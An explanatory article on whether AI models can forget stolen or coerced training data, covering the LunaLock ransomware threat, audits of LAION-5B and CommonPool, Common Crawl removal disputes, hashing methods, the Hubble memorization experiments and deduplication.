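# Whether AI models can forget stolen or coerced data once it has entered their training sets

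## The threat to feed stolen data to AI companies

Generative AI models, which write text or draw pictures on request, learn from a very large collection of files called a training corpus. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web. Training uses the corpus to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The weights do not store files as a hard disk does, but they can encode some items closely enough that a person can recover them from the model, sometimes word for word. This is called memorization. If somebody objects to an item, the developer can delete it from the corpus, but this does not change the weights. Machine unlearning is the study of how to change the weights too, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the item.

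Most disputes over training data are about files that AI companies collected themselves. In the summer of 2025, however, a group of criminals threatened to give these companies stolen data.

### The LunaLock case

Around August 30, 2025, a message from LunaLock, a new ransomware group, appeared on Artists&Clients, a website where independent artists take commissions. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many ransomware groups also copy the files first so that they can threaten to publish them. 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models* reported that LunaLock demanded $50,000 in Bitcoin or Monero, two cryptocurrencies, in a note with a countdown timer. Cyber Daily's *New LunaLock ransomware group emerges with unique extortion tactic* (2025) reported that the owner had four days to pay.

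LunaLock threatened to publish everything, including source code and users' personal data, on a site on Tor, a network that hides where a website is and who visits it. It warned the owner that such a leak could bring fines under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It also threatened to "submit all artwork to AI companies to be added to training datasets."

The threats of a leak and fines were standard. Tammy Harper, a threat intelligence researcher at the security company Flare, told 404 Media that she had never seen extortionists use AI training as a threat. She thought it could work on this kind of victim because artists feel strongly about the subject and LunaLock was counting on them to press the owner to pay. In its message, LunaLock directly urged the site's users to do so.

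LunaLock at first showed no proof of the theft, though the site was down and Google's preview of it displayed the ransom note. Proof came later, when the data became public, according to *Artists&Clients Data Breach* (2025), an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked. The leak included about 95,000 email addresses, along with usernames, IP addresses and scrambled passwords. Either the owner did not pay, or LunaLock took the money and broke its promise to delete the files. The entry does not mention artwork, which is weak evidence either way because the service catalogs account details. There is no public evidence that any artwork from the site reached an AI company.

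ransomware.live's *Lunalock*, a page in a public tracker of ransomware gangs, lists one other LunaLock victim, a Mexican internet provider, and no activity by the group after September 16, 2025. As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of another group making the same threat.

Extortionists meanwhile began using AI for other purposes. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) described a group called FulcrumSec that analyzes stolen files with AI to justify its price. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 700,717 files from the drug maker Novo Nordisk, told a breach-news site that they could save competitors three to five years of work, and first demanded $25 million. Other gangs adopted a tactic closer to LunaLock's warning about fines. In *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026), lawyers at the firm Kennedys said that established gangs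 had begun to send victims AI-written legal analyses. One of these cited the maximum penalties regardless of what kind of data the gang had taken. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, a December 2025 review, found that language models made such gangs faster but found no fundamentally new category of attack.

LunaLock is one small gang with two listed victims, which is weak evidence of a trend. But one claim in the press coverage matters well beyond this gang. Paganini (2025), in *LunaLock Ransomware threatens victims by feeding stolen data to AI models*, wrote that data in an AI model becomes "effectively permanent," whereas leaks on the dark web may fade. If that is right, a victim of this threat has more to fear than a victim of an ordinary leak.

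### Stolen data and coerced data

Stolen data is data that someone copied from a computer system without permission, such as the Artists&Clients database. Coerced data is data that a victim made or handed over under threat. In sextortion, for example, a blackmailer obtains coerced data by frightening a person into making and sending intimate pictures. LunaLock also used threats, but it threatened the site's owner to get money. The artists had drawn their pictures freely, for clients, so the pictures count as stolen.

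The difference between stolen and coerced data matters when a lab searches its corpus for the files. An artist may have posted a finished commission on a portfolio page, where a crawler copied it months before the theft, so finding the drawing in the corpus does not show that it came from the thieves. Every copy of a coerced picture traces back to the threat, so a match is reason enough to remove it. Stolen private messages between an artist and a client resemble coerced data in this respect, because nobody had published them before the theft.

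### How a file becomes part of a model

In a hypothetical case modeled on Artists&Clients, thieves copy 20,000 private drawings and messages from a commission site, and the whole set ends up on an ordinary public website. Several more things have to happen before any of it affects a model.

For stolen files posted online to enter a training corpus through web crawling, a crawler has to find them while they are still online. A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, follows its links, and fetches those pages in turn. For text, it keeps the words on the page, and for pictures, it keeps the image or only the image's address, usually with any caption next to it.

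The developer then filters the collected data. Typical filters remove spam, broken images, pornography, and pictures whose captions do not fit them. Because a stolen drawing looks like any other drawing, and a chat about colors and delivery dates looks like ordinary web text, these filters have no particular basis for removing either. A file's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it reached the corpus, would reveal the theft, but a crawl usually records little more than an address and a date, which are not enough to show that a file was stolen.

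The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated items. If ten sites repost the drawings, deduplication may cut the ten copies to one, but it will not remove the last copy.

In training, software feeds the model small batches of items and measures its error on each batch. A language model has to predict the next piece of a text. Many image models have to restore a picture to which the software has added noise. After each batch the software adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error:

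new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on this batch

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the error rises as that weight rises. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of each step. A large model goes through many such steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. A drawing in an early batch therefore affects every later step, even those on unrelated files, and its influence is not confined to particular weights. This is mainly why unlearning is difficult. Even a lab that had saved the exact adjustment from that batch could not remove the drawing's influence by subtracting it, because all the later adjustments would have been different without it.

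After the main training run, the developer tunes the model on smaller datasets, such as sample conversations, ratings of answers and, at some companies, chats with users. An item that the crawl missed can still enter at this stage. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add an output filter, software that blocks certain outputs without changing the weights, but once it releases the weights for download, it has no practical way to recall them.

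Twenty thousand items would make up only one in 100,000 items in a corpus of two billion, but they may still leave a trace. Researchers have tested this by planting data in a corpus before training.

### Could LunaLock have carried out the threat?

Publishing the files on Tor does little to get them into a model, because ordinary crawlers do not connect to Tor and normally cannot reach leak sites there. Leak sites are typically but not always hosted on Tor, according to Searchlight Cyber. WatchGuard found that the group DeadLock, which listed its first victim in February 2026, runs its leak site on the open web, where crawlers can reach it. LunaLock's site was on Tor, and ransomware.live could not reach it in August 2026.

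Submitting the artwork directly to AI companies, as LunaLock threatened, looks harder still. 404 Media could not establish how the group meant to do it, and a few days later *LunaLock ransomware hits artists/clients with AI training threat* (Çelebi, 2025) still called the method unclear. Labs do take data from outside suppliers, but usually under contract and from suppliers they can identify. A lab probably has little reason to accept files from an extortion gang. Knowing that the files were stolen would expose the lab legally, and it would also risk data poisoning, which means placing items in a corpus to change the model that trains on it. Artists already have similar tools. Paganini points to Glaze and Nightshade, from computer scientist Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, which alter an image so that it looks normal to people but misleads a model in training. A lab that accepted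 artwork from an anonymous sender would not know what the files contained.

That leaves less direct routes, the simplest of which is reposting the files on the open web, where crawlers could find them. Both 404 Media and Paganini raise this possibility. Once a leak is public, anyone with a copy can repost it, so this no longer depends on the gang. LunaLock's threat to leak the data therefore already included much of its threat to have AI companies train on it. For the same reason, paying a ransom gives little protection unless the gang destroys its copies. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B warned Krebs on Security (2026) against trusting one English-language gang, SLSH, to do that. LunaLock had no earlier victims and so no record of keeping promises.

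Stolen files can also reach an AI company through its chatbot. The company's policy for that kind of account determines whether an uploaded file becomes training data. Harper said that people in her field had already half assumed that victims' data could spread this way, because gangs use AI to process what they steal. According to Uren, the group FulcrumSec claimed to have done something similar, using an OpenAI key stolen from the technology company Avnet to have ChatGPT summarize Avnet's own data. Fewer stolen files may reach AI companies this way if, as SentinelOne expects, the more capable gangs move to models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them. Reading a file there does not change the model's weights, and no AI company receives a copy.

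The commercial trade in private data is perhaps the route most worth watching for stolen data reaching AI companies. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation into brokers who ask companies to sell their internal emails, documents and chat messages for AI training, with one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million in the pitches that WIRED reviewed. These offers go to the companies that own the files, but they show that private messages, of the kind a commission site holds, now have a price as training data. Criminals also sell such data. Rapid7's *From Extortion to E-commerce* (2025) traces auctions of stolen data back to the REvil gang in 2020 and names WarLock and Rhysida as groups that have since taken up the practice. CAIS's *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* reported that hackers auctioned data from Mercor, a company that supplies training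 data to OpenAI and Anthropic. No public case connects the two markets, but if a broker passed off a gang's stolen data as clean, a lab that relied on the seller's word about provenance would have trouble noticing.

None of these routes can affect a model that finished training before the theft. A gang also can't force a file into a particular model. It can raise the chance that some later model trains on some of the files, but one case with no known result isn't enough to estimate by how much.

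### Four things that "forget" can mean

Suppose the threat is carried out, and a lab learns that a model it has already released was trained on the 20,000 drawings and messages. The artists ask the lab to make the model forget this data, which could mean any of four things.

1. The lab deletes the files from its corpus. To do this properly it has to find every stored version, including resized images and filtered copies. The weights of the released model do not change at all.

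2. The model stops outputting the files. The lab can get there with an output filter or with further tuning. A user who asks for one of the drawings no longer gets it, but the weights may still hold the information, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

3. The weights match those of a model that never trained on the files. "Match" needs some care here. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the batches, so two runs on the same corpus give different weights. The requirement therefore concerns probabilities. Call the corpus D, the 20,000 items the forget set F, and everything else the retain set. The lab achieves exact unlearning if its procedure produces any given set of weights with the same probability as training on D without F would. Retraining from the start is the obvious way to do it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights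 and aims for a model that behaves roughly like the retrained one.

4. The lab trains its next model without the files. The current model stays as it is, perhaps in use for years.

A lab can take only some of these measures. If it blocks the outputs but keeps the corpus, its next model will learn from the stolen drawings. If it cleans the corpus but then runs a fresh crawl, a repost can bring them back. Victims also have different needs. A client whose home address appears in one of the messages may only want to stop people from getting it out of the model, but an output filter doesn't help an artist who objects to their work having been used to build the product.

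Paganini's phrase "effectively permanent" is too strong for the training corpus and for later models, as long as the lab can find the files and keep them out. It is much harder to say whether the phrase is accurate for the weights of a model already in use.

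## Audits of scraped datasets: what was found and what was removed

A stolen drawing on an open website would probably pass a developer's filters. Auditors have mostly searched open training corpora, which anyone can download, and have found that passports, passwords that still worked, and images of child abuse also got through.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The list contains no pictures, so developers must download them from the links before training. Stability AI and its partners trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on images from parts of the list.

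In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had noticed suspicious content and could not get anyone to act on it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the search. LAION had already run a classifier that scored how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and Thiel's team started with the high-scoring entries. It submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes known abuse images even after small changes. It also searched for the entries most similar to the matches, to find images that were not yet on any list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, then checked the candidates.

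The Stanford team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The Stanford report called its count "a significant undercount." IT World Canada listed the report's reasons, including incomplete lists of known images, pictures that had gone offline, and the classifier's limited accuracy.

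LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023 and then ran its own check (LAION, 2024). In early 2023 it had computed hashes for the pictures. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and identical files always give the same hash, so LAION could compare its hashes with lists from child protection groups without opening the pictures. The Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes of pictures and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched.

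The Canadian list matched 1,129 links and the British one 18, while Thiel's far shorter list matched 1,714. The two large lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links LAION removed. A developer who checked the corpus against only those two would have missed at least 1,089 links, nearly half the total, which matched only hashes from the Stanford audit. This is probably because exact hashes miss altered copies, which PhotoDNA can catch, and because some of Thiel's finds were new to the charities.

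LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material that its partners already knew of, so it doesn't conflict with Thiel's "undercount," which also concerns images that no list contains. To address those images, LAION dropped about 65 million entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption. This was possible because abuse images, unlike stolen drawings, share features that a classifier can learn.

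A smaller case shows how long such material can go unnoticed. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors among the roughly 700,000 in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors that had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

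Amazon made the largest find. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that in 2025 the company found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered to improve its AI models, and removed them before training. According to Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, Amazon made 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, all of them hash matches to known images of real victims. A simple hash check before training can therefore stop a great deal of known material. The size of Amazon's data is not public, so the rate of such material in it can't be calculated from these reports and compared with LAION's.

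Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reported that Amazon could say only that the images came from "external sources." Child safety officials told Bloomberg that this lack of detail could keep the police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims. If investigators don't know where a coerced picture of a minor came from, a hash match won't lead them to the blackmailer. Coerced pictures of adults would not normally be on hash lists.

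### Personal documents and live passwords

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion image links with captions, also taken from Common Crawl. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, one in a thousand. They downloaded the pictures in April 2025, used software to read any text in them, and ran a Microsoft tool that flags names, card numbers and similar data. The tool raised many false alarms, so they checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates.

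The team estimated the number of résumés in the full dataset from a sample. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable pictures, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. The team then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168 documents. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. The team calls the estimate a lower bound because the search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

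Many of the identity documents were on image hosting sites, and Hong and colleagues could not tell whether they came from a data breach or from the people themselves. The researchers traced one military document with a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. But CommonPool's copy came from another site that had reposted it, so deleting the original would not have affected that copy.

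As of early December 2026, no public audit appears to have traced items in a training corpus to a known breach. This is weak evidence that breached files are absent, because an auditor would need the stolen files or their hashes to find them. Thiel had such a list for abuse images, but none of these audits used one for breached files. The closest case came from a victim, an artist who, according to The Register, found pictures from her own 2013 surgery in LAION-5B. She had never agreed to their inclusion, and how they got online is unclear. Hong and colleagues describe a similar complaint about leaked medical records, to which a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible.

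The best count for text is of passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program log in to another. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion web pages. The scanner tried each candidate on the service it belonged to and counted only those that worked. It found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million pages. About 63 percent appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

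The title slightly overstates the evidence. Leon searched the public archive and had no access to DeepSeek's own corpus, which may have left out many of these pages. Most of the credentials were in the archive because website developers had carelessly put them in public code, not because anyone had stolen them. Still, the scan shows that secrets can remain in a standard source of training data.

Leon's company, Truffle Security, worked with the affected services to cancel several thousand keys. A canceled key is harmless even if a model has memorized it, but there is no equivalent remedy for a private message or a drawing.

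### What stayed in use

LAION acted within a day of hearing about the Stanford report. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, more than eight months later, on August 30, 2024. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. LAION asked users to delete their copies or clean them by comparing the old list with the new one and deleting every entry missing from the new one. This method is safe because tens of millions of entries are missing, so the comparison does not reveal which few lead to abuse images. Deleting or cleaning a copy is voluntary, and nobody has published a count of how many users did it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of three earlier retractions, of the image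 collections DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three collections remained available through file sharing and in derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in the months after retraction.

Subsets of LAION-5B have also long been used on their own. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes one of them, LAION-Aesthetics, as widely used to train image generators. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces PLIP, a medical image model, to 32,000 images from LAION-5B and warns that PLIP's developers had not filtered them rigorously. Neither case shows that a particular abuse image was in the subset, and PLIP's subset was so small that it may well have had none.

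The models stayed available longer than the dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by the startup Runway, remained on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until August 29, 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway took it down days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement of old models. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models."

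By then it was too late to fully withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5. A Hugging Face page that a user put up to preserve the model, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original, which means the files are identical. Stability AI told The Register that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and tuned them afterward to reduce bad behavior. It did not say whether the filtered part had contained any of the images.

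Because these datasets hold only links, victims can prevent later users of the list from downloading a picture by having the hosting site delete it. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, advises people to do this. All of CommonPool's links worked when its makers built it in March 2023, and 21.4 percent of those in the sample failed when Hong and colleagues tried them two years later. But a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2023 still has them.

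### Common Crawl and the publishers

Common Crawl supplies data for both image datasets and many text corpora, so a removal there could in principle affect many future models. In a November 2025 Atlantic article, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked for removals. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from The New York Times and from publishers that the Danish Rights Alliance represents. The Atlantic found that both sets of articles were still available, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

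Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to anyone and explained that the organization cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. A "no captures" search result therefore doesn't show what the files contain. Skrenta added that nobody at Common Crawl had claimed that removal was instant or complete.

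Despite their difference in tone, the two accounts agree that the articles stayed in the old files. A publisher who searched the index and found nothing could easily have concluded that they were gone. That same day, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing over two million Dutch news articles from its database, as Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported. This is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit, unless "removing" meant hiding the articles or Common Crawl planned to replace whole files.

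Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported an April letter in which the News/Media Alliance urged Common Crawl to honor removal requests. In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease and desist letter demanding the removal of its members' articles from the existing datasets and suggesting that some of Common Crawl's assurances might amount to misrepresentation. According to Tobitt, Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

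The artists in the hypothetical case would be worse off than these publishers. If Common Crawl visits the website with the stolen messages, the text goes into that month's archive file, and any developer who downloads the file gets it, whether or not the search tools show it. Common Crawl lets website owners opt out, but the owner of this website is whoever reposted the files. Skrenta told The Atlantic that people who don't want their content on the internet shouldn't put it there. Even if that argument applies to newspapers, it doesn't apply to the artists, because someone else stole their messages and put them online.

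### How to trace a file

If a lab agrees to search its corpus for the 20,000 stolen items, the simplest tool is a source log, which records the address and date of every download. If the artists know which website posted the leak, the lab can pull everything that came from it. The dates can also rule out whole datasets. LAION-5B and CommonPool draw on crawls that ended in 2022, so neither can have picked up anything from LunaLock's 2025 leak. A log fails if someone uploads the files to an address that nobody has reported, or if a broker resells them with an invented history.

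Exact hashes let the lab find identical copies of a picture under any file name and on any site. The artists can compute hashes of their originals and send the lab only these codes, so they don't have to hand over the drawings again. The method misses copies whose metadata, the information about author and date stored inside a picture file, has been stripped, because any change to the file changes the hash. It also misses copies that have been resized or saved in another format, which many websites do automatically. A lab that shrinks pictures when it downloads them has to compute the hashes before shrinking them, or it will find no matches.

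Perceptual hashes are designed to detect altered copies of a picture. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether brightness rises from each square to the next in its row, producing 64 bits. A smaller or recompressed copy gives nearly the same bits, so software treats two pictures as a match if no more than a set number of bits differ. PhotoDNA uses a more elaborate hash, but it also looks for close matches rather than exact ones.

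The choice of t is harder than it looks. Suppose 10,000 of the stolen items are drawings and the corpus has two billion pictures. That makes 20 trillion pairs. If the bits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, like coin flips, the chance that two of them differ in at most t places would be

P(t) = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,t)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 64 bits. For t = 10 this is about one in 100 million, which sounds safe but yields some 200,000 false matches in this search. For t = 4 it yields about one, but the search then misses more of the altered copies. Real pictures do worse than coin flips, and line drawings on white paper probably do worse still, because so many of them share the same blank areas. A longer code helps, and someone still has to look at the matches. Heavy cropping, mirroring or redrawing can defeat the method altogether.

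None of this applies directly to the stolen messages. If a website puts a message in new formatting, the hash of the page no longer matches. Searching for long runs of words works better because they survive the formatting, but it misses translations and thorough paraphrases.

Signed content credentials store a picture's provenance in the file itself. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and others developed, a camera or drawing program records who made a picture and how, then signs the record cryptographically so that later changes to the picture or the record can be detected. If an artist signed a drawing and a thief reposted the file unchanged, a lab could read the artist's name and ask for permission. But taking a screenshot or uploading the picture to a website that strips metadata removes the record. Most pictures on the web have no credentials, so a missing record is no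 reason for suspicion. A thief can also add a new signature, which proves who signed the file but not who owns the picture.

Search tools can help victims look for their data in training sets. LAION once ran a website where people could search LAION-5B by description, but Hong and colleagues note that it is no longer accessible and that people now have to run the code locally. For text, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025, which finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. An artist could paste in a sentence from a private message to see whether an OLMo model reproduces it and which document it came from. The tool would miss a paraphrase, and a match can come from a different document that happens to contain the same words.

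Tools of this kind need an open corpus, and the leading labs do not publish their training data. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, even though people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Amazon's reports are a rare account of what a company found in its own data, but they cover only the one type of file it chose to scan for. A closed corpus may be cleaner than LAION-5B, because a rich company can afford better filters, or it may hold more private material, because it includes purchased data and users' chats. An artist who wants to know whether such a company has the stolen drawings can only ask the company or test its models from outside.

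## Experiments that plant data before training

In a planting experiment, researchers choose or invent texts, insert a random selection of them into a corpus, train a model on it, and test what it retained. The texts left out serve as a control group. Since only chance separates them from the planted texts, a consistent difference in how the model handles the two groups must come from the planting. The researchers also know how many times each planted text appears and at what points, whereas anyone testing a finished model from outside has to guess what its corpus contained. If such a model completes a sentence from a private message, the corpus may have held that message once or a hundred times. The model may also have produced the sentence without training on it, because much of what people write is predictable.

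These experiments need a control model trained without the exact passages being tested. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The researchers collected 1,000 passages that the model had memorized, removed every word-for-word copy of them from the corpus, and trained a new version. The new model still completed a significant share of the passages exactly. Licenses were especially common among the memorized texts, and their standard wording probably survived in documents that differed slightly. Without the second model, the researchers would have attributed all of the memorization to the exact copies.

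### The Hubble models

The planting experiment most relevant to stolen data is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of the four combinations of model size and token count, they trained a standard model on web text from Common Crawl and a second model on the same text with planted items.

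The planted items included passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, court records, chats under invented usernames, and biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave a name, nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID code. The team randomly assigned most items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, it removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the items before inserting each copy between two ordinary documents. The inserted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

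Wei and colleagues used three kinds of test. They measured the probability a model assigned to the planted text, which can reveal a faint trace of it. They had the model choose a missing detail, such as a birthplace, from a list, and they gave it the beginning of a text to see whether it would write the rest. They treat the results as lower bounds, since a better prompt might extract more from the same model.

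### Copies, corpus size and model size

In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to raise the passage's probability measurably, but word-for-word recall began to show only at 16 copies. At 16 copies, the model could also supply a missing detail from a biography with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt contained only the person's name. The model often produced email addresses under every kind of prompt but never produced the random ID code from the name alone, so a model can retain some details of a stolen message without retaining others.

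Planting test questions with their answers even once raised accuracy on three of the question sets in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, though, statistical tests could barely distinguish texts planted once from texts never planted.

The chats are the closest match to an artist's private messages. The team gave the 8-billion-parameter model a description of a person's tastes and had it pick that person's username from ten. For chats planted 64 times, it chose correctly in up to 34 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The descriptions had never been in the corpus, so the model had to connect them with what the person had written. It did little better than chance at the reverse task, going from username to description.

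Recall rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test when the same items were planted in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent an item is relative to the whole corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data in larger corpora. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable at fewer copies.

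In a second planting experiment, exact recall of long texts rose steeply with the number of copies and the size of the model. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, planted book excerpts of 8,192 tokens in a corpus of 83 billion tokens, with 500 excerpts at each level from 1 to 128 copies. They then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. Below eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. The 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 46 excerpts at 32 copies, 131 at 64 copies and 248 at 128 copies. The longest passage the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced at 128 copies was 7,000 tokens, from one excerpt.

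Xu and colleagues also found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt started a little way into the excerpt instead of at its first word. An artist who tests a model with a sentence from the middle of a message could therefore get nothing back even though the model has memorized all of it.

### When the item appears in training

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with the planted items appearing only during one half or one quarter of training. When the items appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Versions saved during training show that recall of items with 256 copies rose as the copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then declined. When the items appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model retained more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

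This result is the best evidence that a model can forget an item without anyone trying to remove it. But it comes from small models, and "not memorized" means only that the team's basic tests found nothing. A more thorough search might still find something. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training. This would help little with stolen data, because a lab that knew which files to put first could leave them out altogether. If the lab doesn't know, shuffling will normally scatter copies of the leaked data throughout training, even if a crawler collected them all on one day.

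*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows memorized passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open models, and finds that much of the memorization happens early. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hubble, because the study started from passages already known to be memorized. Some of them occurred many times in the corpus, so later copies could have kept the models from forgetting them. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, mentions that excerpts planted earlier may have been memorized better, but the early and late excerpts came from different sets and may have differed in difficulty.

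Order seems to matter a great deal in fine-tuning, the later stage of training at which users' chats may enter a model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that items planted very late in fine-tuning, in few copies, could leave a stronger trace than earlier items with far more copies. It also found that adding more planted items sometimes greatly increased the memorization of others. This is a problem for planting as a method, because the result for one item may depend on which others were planted. Wei and colleagues had checked for this in Hubble by training three small models, each with only one category of planted text. Each model's recall in its category matched that of the model trained on all the categories. This makes interference between categories unlikely, though it doesn't rule out interference between similar items.

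### Facts without the original wording

In a further Hubble run, the team trained on differently worded paraphrases of each planted biography instead of exact copies. A commercial language model wrote the paraphrases, and a program rejected any that left out a detail.

After training on reworded biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail correctly 89 percent of the time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, compared with 100 percent after training on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies, at least with many copies, apparently because the varied wording made the facts easier to recall from a different prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model could not write the details out, and models trained on paraphrased exam questions scored no better than chance on the originals.

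If people discuss a leak and repeat a client's home address from a stolen message in their own words, a model could learn the address without memorizing the message. For that client, this matters more than whether the model can recall the message word for word.

### How deduplication works

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), summarizing earlier work, calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorization. The obvious remedy is deduplication, and developers usually start with exact copies. Software computes a hash of every document and keeps one document per hash. For the open model K2-V2, this step removed about 17 percent of the documents and left 40.21 billion (*K2-V2*, 2025).

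The standard method for near-copies of text is MinHash:

1. The software cuts each document into short overlapping runs, for example every run of five consecutive words. These runs are known as shingles.

2. It defines the similarity of two documents as the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. This is the Jaccard similarity, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets of shingles.

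3. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so the software gives each document a short signature. It runs all the document's shingles through a hash function, keeps only the smallest result, and repeats this with many different functions. Every shingle in the two documents together has the same chance of giving the smallest result, so the two signatures agree at any one position with probability J.

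4. It splits each signature into b bands of r values and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. The chance that a pair gets this far is 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

5. It checks these pairs, groups documents above a set similarity (often 0.8) into clusters, and keeps one document from each cluster.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline with 14 bands of 8 values. By the formula, it would compare 92 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but only about 5 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Using fewer bands reduces the work but misses more pairs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used 8 bands of 8 values on a corpus of old Polish texts and gives a 0.77 chance of comparing a pair with a similarity of 0.8, so it would miss nearly a quarter of such pairs. Some developers add a stricter last check. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts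 the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other.

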